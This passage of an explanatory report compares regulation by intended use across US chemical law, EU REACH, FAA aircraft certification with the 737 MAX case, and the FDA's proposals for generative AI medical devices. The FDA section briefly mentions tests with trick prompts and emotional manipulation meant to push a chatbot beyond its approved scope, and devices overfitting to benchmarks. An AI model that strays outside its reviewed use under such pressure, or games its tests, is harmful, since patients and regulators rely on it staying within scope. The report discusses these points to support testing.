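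On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit ruled unanimously for separate findings. It held that the EPA had no authority to judge methylene chloride "as a whole", and struck down that finding and the 2024 restrictions based on it. The court also said the EPA had set the threshold for unreasonable risk too low, because the statute must allow for some risk.

### What belongs to a use

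The EPA must also decide how to describe a use, including what precautions workers take. In 2020 it assumed that workers handling methylene chloride wore suitable protective equipment. A legal brief published by the environmental group NRDC (2021) argued that this unsupported assumption let the agency avoid finding an unreasonable risk in six workplace uses. In its 2022 finding, the EPA ignored the benefit of protective equipment. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the Fifth Circuit called such equipment "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of using the solvent and held that the EPA must count it where there is evidence that workers wear it. The same use can therefore pass or fail depending on how consistently workers wear the equipment in the workplaces that supply the evidence.

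Separate findings also make it matter more which uses the EPA examines. The 2024 rule barred the agency from leaving out any use. The 2025 proposal would let it omit uses that involve very little exposure, so that it could meet its deadlines. This would save effort, but the omitted uses would get less scrutiny than the others. *The East Fork Decision*, in National Law Review, advises companies to engage with the EPA when it draws up its list of uses. The proposal does not settle what should happen when somebody discovers a use after the evaluation has ended, and invites suggestions from the public.

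The EPA sent a final version of its revised risk evaluation rule to the White House budget office on 4 November 2026, and Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) described it as still pending on 23 November. Until it takes effect, the 2024 rule remains in the regulations, although it conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *East Fork*. Other circuits do not have to follow that ruling, and cases over two more solvents are pending in the Third and Eighth Circuits. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* explains that a different Fifth Circuit panel dismissed a challenge to the asbestos rule on 19 November without considering what *East Fork* meant for it.

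### REACH: no data, no market

The European Union's regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) took effect in 2007. A company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. Unlike TSCA, REACH also applied this duty to existing substances, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. Substances that were the most hazardous or made in the largest volumes had the earliest deadlines. By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

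The more of a substance a company makes or imports, the more information it must provide. A company in a higher quantity band must also meet the requirements of the lower bands.

| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, skin allergy, a bacterial test for mutations, short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish, a safety assessment |
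| 100 | A 90-day toxicity study, a study of harm to the developing fetus, long-term harm to water fleas and fish |
| 1,000 | A fetal study in a second species, a study of fertility and offspring, in some cases a cancer study |

A company can leave out a required test if, for example, it can justify relying on results for a similar substance. Some old substances in the lowest band need only data on their physical properties.

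Tonnage is a rough stand-in for exposure. A regulator can verify how much of a substance a company sells more easily than how customers use it, and a substance made in large amounts probably reaches more people. But a thousand tonnes inside sealed pipes may expose fewer people than five tonnes in a spray. The tonnage bands also apply to each company separately, so ten importers could each bring in 900 kg without any of them having to register.

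A company can register a substance without ECHA approving it. The agency checks that the file is complete, and the company may start making or importing the substance three weeks after submitting the file unless the agency objects. A more thorough examination of the data may come years later or not at all.

### Exposure scenarios

A company that registers 10 tonnes or more of a hazardous substance must also assess the uses it knows about. For each one it writes an exposure scenario, a description of the conditions under which the use is safe, such as how long a worker may handle the substance and with what ventilation. The test for many health effects is

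estimated exposure ÷ derived no-effect level < 1,

where the derived no-effect level usually comes from animal studies, much like a pesticide's acceptable dose. Suppose this level is 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air and workers brushing on a solvent would breathe 400. The ratio is 4, so the use fails. If extraction fans remove 90% of the vapour, exposure falls to 40, the ratio to 0.4, and the use passes. The scenario must then require the fans.

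The supplier attaches the scenarios to the safety data sheet it sends to customers, and each customer compares them with how it uses the substance. (The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose AI models to inform firms that build on them.) A customer whose use is not covered can change its process to fit a scenario, switch to another substance, or find a supplier whose scenarios cover the use. It can also tell its supplier about the use, and the supplier must then assess the use or explain why it cannot support it.

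A customer that does not want to reveal its process to a supplier can write its own safety report. It must finish the report within 12 months of receiving the registered substance's data sheet, and notify ECHA within six months. A firm that uses less than a tonne of the substance a year can skip the report, but it must still notify ECHA and take suitable precautions. The maker is therefore responsible only for the uses it knows about, and a buyer that uses the substance in another way takes over the duty to assess that use.

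### How good are the registration files?

This arrangement depends on the quality of the original data, which has often been poor. In 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment published a screening of 1,932 registration files for substances in the 1,000-tonne band. The institute judged 58% of the files deficient on at least one requirement and found only one that clearly met them all. The rest needed closer review than the screening allowed.

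In 2018 ECHA completed 286 detailed checks of its own and found that 211 of the files, or 74%, lacked important safety information. ECHA picks files it has reason to doubt, so the rate among all files is probably lower. The law originally required it to check only 5% of files in each band. The European Commission raised this to 20% in 2020, and by the end of 2023 ECHA had checked about a fifth of all full registrations.

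When a file falls short, ECHA orders the company to supply the missing studies. These can take years, and the substance normally stays on sale in the meantime. Under "no data, no market", companies have thus often been able to sell substances with incomplete files. Still, most notices for new chemicals in the United States contained no test results that anyone could check.

The information also has to reach the buyer intact. In 2023, inspectors in 28 European countries found faults in 35% of the safety data sheets they examined.

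### Authorisation use by use

REACH has a stricter rule for some of the most hazardous substances, including certain chemicals that cause cancer or infertility. Once the EU puts a substance on its authorisation list, nobody may use it after a set date without permission for that particular use. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately or, for substances with no safe threshold, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Customers can rely on their supplier's authorisation if they keep to its conditions.

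Since November 2017, factories have needed authorisation under REACH to use 1,2-dichloroethane as a solvent. They do not need it to turn the chemical into vinyl chloride for PVC, which accounts for almost all of the tonnage, because REACH exempts substances that a company consumes in making another one.

Applicants have an incentive to define a use broadly. A group of companies applied to use chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, for "functional chrome plating" and other purposes at hundreds of sites. The Commission authorised this in 2020, but the European Parliament sued, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled most of the authorisation. The Commission had granted it even though its scientific advisers had found serious gaps in the evidence on workers' exposure. Data from a few workshops are weak evidence about exposure in the others when one "use" covers so many different workshops.

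### From the aircraft hangar to the bathroom

Methylene chloride shows how the two laws handle a use missing from the label. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described 13 workers who had died since 2000 while using it to strip the coating from bathtubs. The deaths involved ten paint strippers, including six marketed to the aircraft industry, and none of the labels mentioned bathtubs.

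The place mattered because the same amount of vapour is far more concentrated in a small room. If 100 grams of methylene chloride, about a third of a cup, evaporates in a closed bathroom of 10 cubic metres, the vapour reaches roughly 2,900 parts per million. In a hangar of 10,000 cubic metres, the average would be about 3 parts per million. American workplace rules set a short-term limit of 125 parts per million, and the EPA's 2024 restrictions set one of 16. The Fifth Circuit criticised the gap between these limits, but the bathroom concentration is far above both.

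| | Under TSCA | Under REACH's general rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker of the solvent** | Gives no notice, because the substance was on the first inventory; reports any evidence of substantial risk | Registers it with data and writes scenarios for the uses it knows about |
| **Maker of the stripper** | Reports any evidence of substantial risk | Passes the safe conditions on to its customers |
| **Bathtub refinisher** | Has no duty to assess the use; obeys any EPA restriction | Compares the bathroom with the scenario, then changes its method or product, asks its supplier to cover the use, or takes on the assessment itself |
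| **Authorities** | The EPA must discover the use, find an unreasonable risk and issue a rule | ECHA checks some files; the EU can restrict the use |

REACH requires someone to assess the risks of using a stripper in a bathroom before the work starts, but that person may run a two-man business and never read the exposure scenario. After deaths in Europe as well, the EU banned the sale of these strippers to consumers. From 2012, it also banned tradespeople from using them outside industrial premises, though member states can allow trained professionals to do so.

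In the United States, a significant new use rule could not have helped, because people were already using the product to strip bathtubs. The EPA banned it for consumer paint removal in 2019 but did not restrict its use by professional refinishers until 2024. The *East Fork* ruling struck down the 2024 restrictions. Unless a higher court or a new EPA rule restores them, refinishers will have to follow only the general workplace limits and any state bans.

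## Aircraft: certified for a range of operating conditions

The maker of an aircraft cannot be sure how buyers will use it. A plane may carry tourists, parcels or cameras, and its use may change several times. But whether it stays in the air depends mostly on physical conditions such as its weight, its speed and the weather, so American regulators test an aircraft over a range of these conditions and largely ignore the purpose of the flight.

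### From the Air Commerce Act to the type certificate

Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a mass poisoning, but aviation companies asked for regulation themselves. According to FAA (2012), a short history by the Federal Aviation Administration, industry leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) was intended to "encourage and regulate" the use of aircraft in commerce. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. A new Aeronautics Branch, which later became the FAA, issued the first regulations that December.

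In March 1927 the branch granted its first type certificate, an approval of a design, to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. According to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, the regulations required a maker to submit drawings, descriptions of the engine and structure, and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. Inspectors checked that the plane matched the drawings, and then it had to pass flight tests. Buhl marketed the Airster for crop-dusting, aerial photography and freight, and one certificate covered all three uses.

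A maker could build planes without a type certificate, but then each one had to go through the same analysis and tests. With a certificate, the evidence from one plane counted for all the copies. That was reasonable only if the copies were the same, so the maker had to swear every three months that none had deviated from the approved design.

### The steps today

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the modern process into seven phases. A company first briefs the agency on its design and applies for a type certificate. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the agency can write special conditions. It can also grant exemptions, or accept a different safety measure that works equally well.

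The company next drafts certification plans, which state how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA reviews these plans in advance, so the two sides agree on what will count as proof before the company produces most of it. During testing, the agency inspects prototypes to check that they match the design, and oversees flight tests. If the design meets the whole certification basis, the FAA issues the type certificate. (Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar sequence for the most capable AI models.)

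Once the FAA is also satisfied with the company's factory and quality controls, it issues a production certificate, which allows the company to mass-produce the design. Each civil aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before anyone may legally fly it. The agency issues one if the finished aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition.

### A range of conditions instead of a list of uses

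The rules for large aircraft in eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* include requirements for weight, centre of gravity, stall speed, take-off distance, and climbing with one engine dead. The maker shows that the plane is safe throughout a range of such conditions, and the limits of that range go into the flight manual. Equipment must also work in the turbulence, lightning and rain that the plane can reasonably be expected to meet.

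Testers can't fly every combination of weight, speed and altitude, so they concentrate on the extremes. Engineers know how lift and stress change with speed and weight, so they can calculate what happens between the tested points. They also know when a plane's behaviour changes abruptly, such as when it stalls, and can test those conditions directly. Drug companies have no comparable theory for predicting how a drug tested in one disease will work in another.

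A certified range is also useful only if pilots keep the aircraft within it. They have training and instruments that show speed and altitude, and they can lose their licences if they break the rules. The law requires them to obey the limits in the manual, much as it requires farmers to follow a pesticide label, except that the manual limits how they fly, not the purpose of the flight. An owner who switches from carrying freight to surveying whales needs no new type certificate if the plane stays within its limits. If the owner wants to cut a camera hatch in the floor, however, the FAA has to approve the design change.

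The FAA sorts aircraft into categories that only determine which design standards apply. The National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)* explains that a "transport category" airplane need not belong to an airline, and a "commuter category" one need not carry commuters. Until the FAA rewrote its rules for small planes in 2017, the standards required a plane in the normal category to withstand manoeuvring loads of up to 3.8 times gravity, and one in the acrobatic category up to 6 times.

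The purpose of a flight matters more in the operating rules, which are separate from certification. An airline may have to install more equipment or follow tighter limits than a private owner of the same model, because the FAA expects greater safety when a company carries the public.

The FAA does certify aircraft by purpose for some special work. An aircraft in the restricted category can be approved for jobs such as crop-dusting or patrolling pipelines without meeting standards that are inappropriate for that work. But its operator must follow limits written for the job and may not carry paying passengers.

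### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft systems can also fail within the approved range. For transport aircraft, the FAA requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these guideline figures.

| Failure | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
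| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or once in a billion hours. The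 EPA similarly makes all uses of a pesticide share one acceptable dose, but the British regulators never counted the hazards.

Nobody can test a whole aircraft to this standard. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take a thousand planes flying day and night about 340 years. Makers instead test parts and calculate how often a fatal combination of failures should occur.

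Suppose a crash requires two parts to fail in the same hour, and each part fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the parts will fail together once in 10 billion hours, a tenth as often as the standard allows. To show that one part fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, testers need 300,000 hours without a failure, which they can get in about four months by running 100 copies on a test bench.

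The calculation depends heavily on the two parts failing independently. If one in every 1,000 failures of the first part also disables the second, perhaps because they share a power supply, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. A hidden failure can be worse. If nobody can tell that the first part has failed until an inspection every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5% of the time. The expected rate is then one crash in 20 million hours, fifty times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules, tightened the requirements for hidden failures and made the necessary inspections mandatory.

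This arithmetic works poorly for software and pilots. Software doesn't wear out, and two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake. The FAA therefore also looks at how the maker developed and checked a complex system. The agency doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots will make errors, but a maker may count on them to deal with a failure if this takes no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA warns that any such analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions.

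### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. A company that changes an approved design such as this one can apply to amend the existing certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, the altered parts and anything they affect must generally meet current standards. The rest can keep its earlier approval, so the maker doesn't have to prove again that a wing unaffected by the change is strong enough. The rule is stricter than 510(k) clearance for medical devices, which can be based on similarity to an older product.

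Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received an amended certificate in March 2017. The certification basis combined rules dating from 1967 to 2012. The aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Airlines wanted that similarity so their pilots could switch to the new model without expensive simulator training.

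MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the plane meets the air.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to work at low speed too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, described how a relatively benign function had become a much more aggressive one. The MAX still carried the same passengers on the same routes, but its software now had a second use, and the review questioned whether anyone had properly examined the consequences.

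Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The ban on single failures covers only those with catastrophic effects, so this rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

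On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not report that step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

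On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do. It estimated in a risk analysis that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after the two crashes had killed 346 people in total.

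### Who had checked the design?

The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to check compliance on its behalf. Company engineers know the design better than officials do, and the arrangement frees the agency's few specialists for the most critical work. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the maker is responsible for meeting the rules and that the FAA may police compliance through spot checks. Before the crashes, an FAA certification guide for applicants set out a transition to "progressively less direct involvement" in their compliance work.

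The FAA was too little involved with MCAS to know what it was delegating. The international review found that the agency had too few specialists on the project and that they knew too little about how MCAS worked (Insurance Journal, 2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the review found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the checking. The panel did not reject delegation, but it wanted better communication about what the FAA was certifying.

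The reviewers also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. They thought the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover how changes add up, how they interact with existing systems, or how pilots cope with the result. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The House committee's Democratic staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. They also blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight".

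In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge for more than $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. That admission weakens the claim of compliance, because the FAA had approved the pilot training without knowing what the software could do.

The crashes are weak evidence against testing aircraft over a range of conditions. According to the review, airliners worldwide had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The part of the process that failed was the one least supported by measurement. Engineers could calculate the forces on the tail, but they relied on an assumption about how quickly a startled crew would make sense of several alarms at once, and the crews had no training on MCAS.

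FAA (2021), a review of the redesigned aircraft, listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too steeply, and pilots can overpower it. The FAA also required simulator training before it let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020.

The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information about their systems to the FAA, and managers may not interfere with employees who do the agency's checks. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about pilots on which the design relies. In its 2024 guidance, the agency also asks makers to document the response times they expect from pilots, though it still has no accepted way to calculate how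 often a crew will respond incorrectly.

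## The FDA and medical devices built on general-purpose AI models

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. As Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably be outside the FDA's authority, but could fall under it if it also produced diagnoses.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products, fit this system badly. A company may offer an app only for diabetes, but a patient can ask it about chest pain, and the model inside can probably answer. FDA staff listed two difficulties in a presentation on generative AI, which produces new text or images: open-ended inputs and outputs make the intended use hard to define, and the model often comes from a firm other than the device maker. That firm may also change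 the model after the FDA has reviewed the device.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them cleared through the 510(k) route, and found no sign that any of them used generative AI. In June 2026, however, the company UpDoc announced that it had an authorised generative AI device.

### UpDoc: a chatbot attached to a calculator

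UpDoc's app tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it (K253281) on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the notification. Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients type their readings into. The agency regulates both under a rule for calculators that predict lung function.

According to the clearance letter and company summary in FDA (2025), a clinician must prescribe the app and enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target glucose level and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The app calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules, and by default it cannot change the dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek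 medical attention.

The FDA's public records on UpDoc never mention a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the device's maker described it as the first cleared software device to use large language models with patients. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, examined a patent in which the language model handles the conversation and a clinical algorithm sets the dose. The finished product may differ from the patent, but the FDA's records also separate a "Conversation Service" from a "Clinical Service".

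If this interpretation is right, the company limited the device's use by restricting the model to a narrow task. The model could still cause harm by recording a number wrongly. If a patient says 150 and the app records 250, the calculator will apply the clinician's rules correctly to the wrong number. The 20% limit reduces the effect of a single mistake, but four 20% increases in a row would roughly double the dose unless the clinician's maximum prevented it. The lock also works only if the software recognises the symptoms a patient mentions.

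The company did no clinical testing. It submitted software and cybersecurity tests, along with studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "not applicable". Neither public record gives an error rate for the conversation software.

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that the company may make without a new notification if each one passes agreed tests. The company can add newly approved insulins or another language, for example, but the dose calculation must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan's published categories do not mention replacing a language model. The company has to work out whether a change outside the plan needs a new clearance.

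Some newer products rely more heavily on the model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft preliminary reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not allow sale. Because the product is the text the model writes, their makers cannot use a fixed calculation to produce the medical content.

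### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it does not set out what evidence companies should submit or address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it describes. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says the approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. Rick Abramson, who heads the FDA's digital health centre, has said that formal guidance is the goal.

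The agency suggests judging risk on two axes. One measures how independently a function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs somebody to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts alone.

The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's examples. Among functions that only give information, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to hospital, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment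 for a stroke.

A maker cannot lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. The user also matters, because a patient may miss a mistake that a specialist would catch. For a chatbot, the FDA would look at realistic conversations from beginning to end, such as one in which a patient starts by asking what long-acting insulin is and finishes by asking how much to take tonight.

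The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without these, the business group argues, two companies could describe similar devices differently, and a small difference in wording could bring much heavier requirements. The FDA faced the same difficulty in its 1998 guidance on general and specific uses, which also relied on examples. The Chamber also opposes ranking a function higher merely because patients use it, arguing that the ranking should depend on whether anybody checks the output before it affects care. This refinement is reasonable, because a doctor can check an app's list of questions for the next appointment but probably not its advice about tonight's insulin.

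### Ten elements of benchmarking

Before sale, the maker would put the device through a large set of non-clinical tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The FDA proposes ten elements, and makers would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | How quickly the device tells a patient to get help; false alarms and missed ones |
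| Safety | Staying within scope | Trick prompts, emotional manipulation, long conversations that wander; refusal of proper requests |
| Safety | Uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
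| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, users' excessive trust |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, reworded questions, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Differences between groups | Accents, dialects, literacy, demographics |
| Independent action | Use of tools | Recognising tool errors, pausing for human approval before irreversible steps |

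The scope tests address the problem of several uses most directly. No company can test a diabetes app's answers to every other medical question, but it can test whether the app declines to answer such questions. A doctor normally decides whether a patient gets a drug for an off-label use, whereas a patient can ask a chatbot about something outside its reviewed use without anyone else knowing.

If testers make 3,000 out-of-scope requests and the app declines them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. If 100,000 patients each make one such request a year, the app could still answer up to about 100 of them. The bound applies only if the test requests resemble what patients ask, and someone trying to get around the limits will search for requests that work.

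The FDA would have device makers set the passing score in advance and use graders independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it met the same standard of independence. Using one would make large tests cheaper, but two models trained on similar material may make the same errors, so clinicians would still need to check a sample of the grades.

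### Why test the finished device?

The FDA wants makers to test the device as patients or doctors will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A device's behaviour also depends on the maker's instructions to the model, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and the screen that displays them. The same model could be safe in UpDoc but dangerous in an app that lets it choose the dose. Testing UpDoc's language model on insulin dosing would reveal little about UpDoc if the model never calculates a dose, and it would not test the lock. Similarly, Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous because of its solvent.

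Testing finished devices may require ten companies building on one model to repeat much of the same work. Pesticide companies can avoid some repetition by reusing toxicity studies of an active ingredient when they add a crop. A device maker may have less to reuse, because new instructions or filters can change how the model answers almost any question.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device will perform in a clinic, so the FDA proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation. In order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients, it lists five methods:

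1. **Retrospective evaluation:** testers run the device on inputs from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the device runs during real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its outputs.
3. **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** researchers follow new patients while the device is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

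Not every device would need a prospective study, but the cheaper methods leave gaps. Retrospective evaluation is a poor test of a chatbot that gathers information, because old records don't contain patients' answers to the new follow-up questions it asks. Shadow deployment shows whether the outputs were right, but not whether a tired doctor would have accepted a wrong one. The Chamber has asked for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

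For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. The choice of comparator could decide whether a device passes, because one that matches the median clinician might still fall short of the panel.

### Can an AI system sit a doctor's exam?

The agency bases this approach on how doctors qualify. It notes that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, and senior doctors supervise the early years of practice. According to Innolitics, the paper cites three academic sources for the idea: Patel and Blumenthal (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026), and Freyer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). Digital Health Insights describes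 this type of regulation as exam-style testing combined with supervised pilots, periodic re-evaluation and a defined scope of practice.

If the test cases are a random sample of real ones, 3,000 cases without a dangerous answer give the same upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers for an AI system as for a doctor. An AI system is also easier to test, because testers can give it far more cases than a doctor could sit through and can repeat each one. If every copy is identical, one set of results covers them all, as it does for aircraft built to the same type certificate.

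A medical exam is useful because good answers suggest that the doctor will also handle other cases well, even though the questions are not a random sample of the doctor's future patients. A doctor who can explain why a drug is dangerous in kidney failure will probably recognise the danger in the next patient, however that patient describes the problem. It is an open question whether an AI system's good answers also predict how well it will handle other cases, and there are several reasons for doubt.

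One problem is that the test questions may have been in the model's training data. The FDA acknowledges this problem with public benchmarks, and FDA staff, in a summary of the agency's 2024 advisory meeting, note the related risk of overfitting, in which a model does well on the benchmark but worse elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret would help, though companies could still tune their devices to the kind of question asked.

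Errors may also cluster in unexpected places. A device that gave bad advice to every dialysis patient would still score 99% if those patients made up 1% of the cases and it got every other case right. A doctor with that score would be unlikely to have such a gap. The FDA's tests of different groups could find it, but only if someone thought to test dialysis patients as a separate group.

Finally, a device can give different answers to the same question. A device that answers a particular question dangerously one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing if testers ask it once, and about a 12% chance if they ask it 20 times. A score that also held up on reworded questions and on kinds of case the developers had never seen would be evidence for the analogy with doctors. If the score fell sharply, a larger exam of the same kind would not help much.

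A flaw in a widely used model also affects more people than a doctor's blind spot, because it reaches everyone who uses the model rather than one doctor's patients, but one correction can fix every copy.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general ability like a person's, and wants makers to test specific tasks under defined conditions. Its examples, such as gathering information and recognising when a patient needs urgent care, closely match the FDA's ten elements, so the two sides differ less on the tests than on what to conclude from a good result. The Chamber's caution seems right, because although a medical licence lets a doctor treat a wide range of patients, a diabetes app's good score is weak evidence of how it would handle chest pain.

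### When another company owns the model

A device maker that uses another company's model may know little about how that company trained it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its safeguards. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

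This resembles how chemical suppliers in Europe pass safety information to their customers, except that the developer could refuse and any information provided would go to the regulator instead. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Device makers could give developers some incentive by preferring models with a file, particularly if the file made the device makers' own reviews easier.

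The file could also include a promise to announce updates. A new version of a model can change the behaviour of every device built on it, even if the device makers change nothing. An aircraft maker can often show that a new engine doesn't affect the tail, but nobody can yet say with similar confidence which answers a model update will leave unchanged. The FDA suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a change and asks how to handle changes that the model's developer initiates. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for a fixed version and advance notice. In 2024 it also proposed rerunning tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

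Such tests have to be large. If an update doubles the rate of dangerous errors from 1% to 2%, errors in a nightly run of 100 cases would rise from about one to two, which could easily be chance. In a run of 2,000, they would rise from about 20 to 40, which would be hard to miss.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance.

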